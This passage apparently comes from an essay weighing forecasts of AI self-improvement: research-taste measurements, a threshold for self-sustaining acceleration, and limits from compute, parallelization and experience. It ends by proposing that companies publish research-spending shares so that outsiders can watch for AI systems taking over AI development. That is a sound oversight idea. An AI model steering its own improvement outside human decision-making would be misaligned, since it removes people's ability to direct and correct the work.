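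As a rough calculation, suppose that choosing problems and designing experiments count equally, so that overall taste doubles when both double. If problem choice doubles every 15.7 ECI points, the rate at which experimental taste improved before December 2025, overall taste doubles about every 7.1 points, only slightly faster than Kokotajlo assumed. If problem choice isn't improving at all, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than he assumed. The evidence that models are worse than people at choosing problems is fairly weak, and there is even less evidence about how fast they are improving. The jump from 51% to 88% therefore depends on problem choice, which nobody has measured well.

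Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as in experiments on one chip. This may be wrong even if today's models are equally good at both, because models get much less practice with large runs.

The trend must also continue for years. At 15 ECI points a year, taste would double about 6.5 times in two years. Opus 5.5 is now 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so a model in late 2028 would be about 210 times as efficient and would match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in 11 minutes. But the experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, so each took roughly 49 minutes of chip time, and even a model with perfect taste would usually have to run one experiment to produce the result. Such a model could still increase its lead by reaching results that the experts never reached, but it couldn't keep halving the time for the same result.

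The measurement is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, and at the slow end (8.8), TasteVal would give Kokotajlo no reason to expect faster progress.

The dates for superintelligence also depend on how ability at AI research translates into general ability. The model defines superintelligence as an AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it mainly simulates progress in AI research, and the modelers say they convert research ability into general ability only very roughly. If Reed is right that skill at medicine or management needs experience in those fields, an AI could undergo a taste-only singularity and still not be superintelligent by this definition. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments.

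### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people, chips and other outside inputs. They call such continued acceleration self-sustaining. AI can speed up research a great deal without making acceleration self-sustaining, because each improvement may speed up the next by too little to offset the growing difficulty of research.

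Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the *r* in Davidson's formula. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, so *r* is 1. The 6.5 comes from past models, in which ECI rises by about that many points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). A doubling of efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

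Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Nobody has measured this gain properly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives

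ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09 per ECI point

This is below the threshold, and the true figure may be even lower, because staff probably overestimated their productivity and research depends on chips as well as their work. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the other half of the calculation is about Opus 4.8.

But 0.09 is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the first seven points had brought no benefit and the last nine the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be ln 4 / 9, or 0.154, which equals the threshold.

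The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of training has been growing tenfold a year. If research inputs only tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.073, so even an estimate of 0.09 would mean self-sustaining acceleration had begun. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than before. If they grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 0.225.

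### Adding taste to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work. In their model, a better AI helps by doing more research with each unit of compute spent running AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add the benefit of better experiments. If taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points, the value of each unit of experimental compute grows exponentially at a rate of ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.151, per point.

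Taste alone would therefore fall just short of 0.154, even if a company spent its whole research budget on AI-directed experiments. The gap is small because a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, and taste doubles with every 4.6 points.

The same evidence also gives different results in the two forecasting models. Kokotajlo's simulations are already evenly split when taste doubles every 8 points. With Cunningham and colleagues' central values, taste would have to double every 4.5 points to sustain the acceleration on its own. The gap must come from the models' other assumptions, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, and TasteVal can't show which of these are right.

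Real companies also pay to run AI researchers, so the full calculation is

gain per ECI point = γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.151 × share on experiments that AI directs

Here γ is how much more research work an AI does per unit of computing power when its ECI score rises by one point. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, based on two older studies of different tasks. The table shows the gain for several ways of dividing a budget, including some that still give people a third. Values in the table above 0.154 mean that the acceleration sustains itself.

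| People | Experiments | AI researchers | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.225 | γ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.150 | **0.188** | **0.225** |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.151 | **0.158** | **0.166** |
| 33% | 17% | 50% | 0.100 | 0.138 | **0.175** |
| 33% | 60% | 7% | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 |

Jaffe and Sherburn find that when AI does everything, progress sustains itself for almost any split between experiments and AI researchers if γ is above about 0.21. Most of the range for γ is above that value.

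When a third of spending still goes to people, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range for γ, and nowhere in that range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The reason is that better AI multiplies only part of the research effort. If the AI-run part, with two-thirds of the spending, becomes twice as productive while the people's work stays the same, total effort rises by a factor of only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, so each step of the loop has a smaller gain to build on.

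A third is a realistic share, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing earlier frontier models. The last row of the table is probably closest to how companies used to spend their money, with most of their research compute going to experiments. Even that row relies on the generous assumption that AI directs every experiment.

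Cutting the human payroll would not necessarily solve the problem, because ten people who choose all the research directions might cost very little and still delay all the other work. The calculation uses an input's share of spending to measure its importance, which works for small changes when a company spends efficiently but could understate how much these ten people matter.

Jaffe and Sherburn must also assume that γ doesn't already include better taste. This is doubtful, because an AI that does more research per hour of thinking presumably does so partly by making better choices. With γ at 0.225 and an even split between experiments and AI researchers, counting only half the measured taste gain would reduce the total from 0.188 to 0.150, just below the threshold.

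### Limits from computing power

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes the assumption in most forecasting models that a company can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. A company that doubles everything in a factory can produce twice as many goods, but if it doubles its research staff, both halves may discover the same thing, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing.

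Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the project, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

The speed of AI self-improvement depends on how quickly an AI company gets better at dividing up research. If this ability grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it grows more slowly, an intelligence explosion may take longer, or progress may speed up and then continue at a steady pace. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is most likely. They could find out by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

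Trammell treats better taste as a separate way to speed up research, especially useful when extra researchers no longer help. Suppose a project needs 12 week-long rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the one before. Adding a thousand researchers can't finish it in under 12 weeks, but a researcher with twice the taste might need only six rounds. Even perfect taste leaves at least one round, so the project still takes at least a week, or a month if the experiment is a large training run.

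Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains depended on scale, and Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean:

capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Under this model, an AI with superb research taste could discover excellent algorithms years before its company had enough chips to benefit from them.

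The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that company leaders will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, however good the models become. He considers this a fairly minor obstacle, but thinks it makes runaway self-improvement less likely.

### Limits from experience

Lambert expects AI progress to look closer to linear than exponential because each part of the self-improvement loop loses some of the benefit. His strongest reasons concern skill. Agents are good at improving a single metric, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and keep track of many goals at once. He says over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model's other abilities must not suffer.

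TasteVal supports part of Lambert's argument and weakens another part. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. Models have since beaten experts at choosing small experiments, so at least some of that intuition was easier to automate than he expected. But each TasteVal task has a single score, and he expected agents to do well on such tasks. The test offers little evidence about whether agents can balance a dozen goals when developing a model that millions of people use.

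Uneven skill could also produce only a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. It can't become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the other part. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Models also get the most practice in the first area and the least in the second.

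In *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe a similar pattern over time. Each new generation of agents quickly makes the improvements it can, then stops making progress. The company then gets more for its money by paying people to continue the work until stronger models or better tools arrive. This would keep people's share of research spending above zero, which makes Cunningham and colleagues' condition harder to meet.

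Progress could accelerate from one generation to the next even if returns diminish within each generation. If taste keeps improving quickly, each new model could reach many more improvements than the last and arrive sooner. The forecast also depends on what people contribute after the agents stop. A slightly better model could replace them if they mostly try more of the same adjustments, but changing the question or recognizing that the whole approach is wrong uses the part of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure.

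More agents may not help much if they converge on the same approaches, as Anthropic's nine agents did. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, partly by letting models keep learning from different work.

Companies could greatly improve these forecasts without revealing any research secrets. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, since outsiders have no data on the last. A falling share for people would be a warning that AI systems were taking over the work of improving AI, especially if the remaining staff no longer made most of the decisions about what to study.
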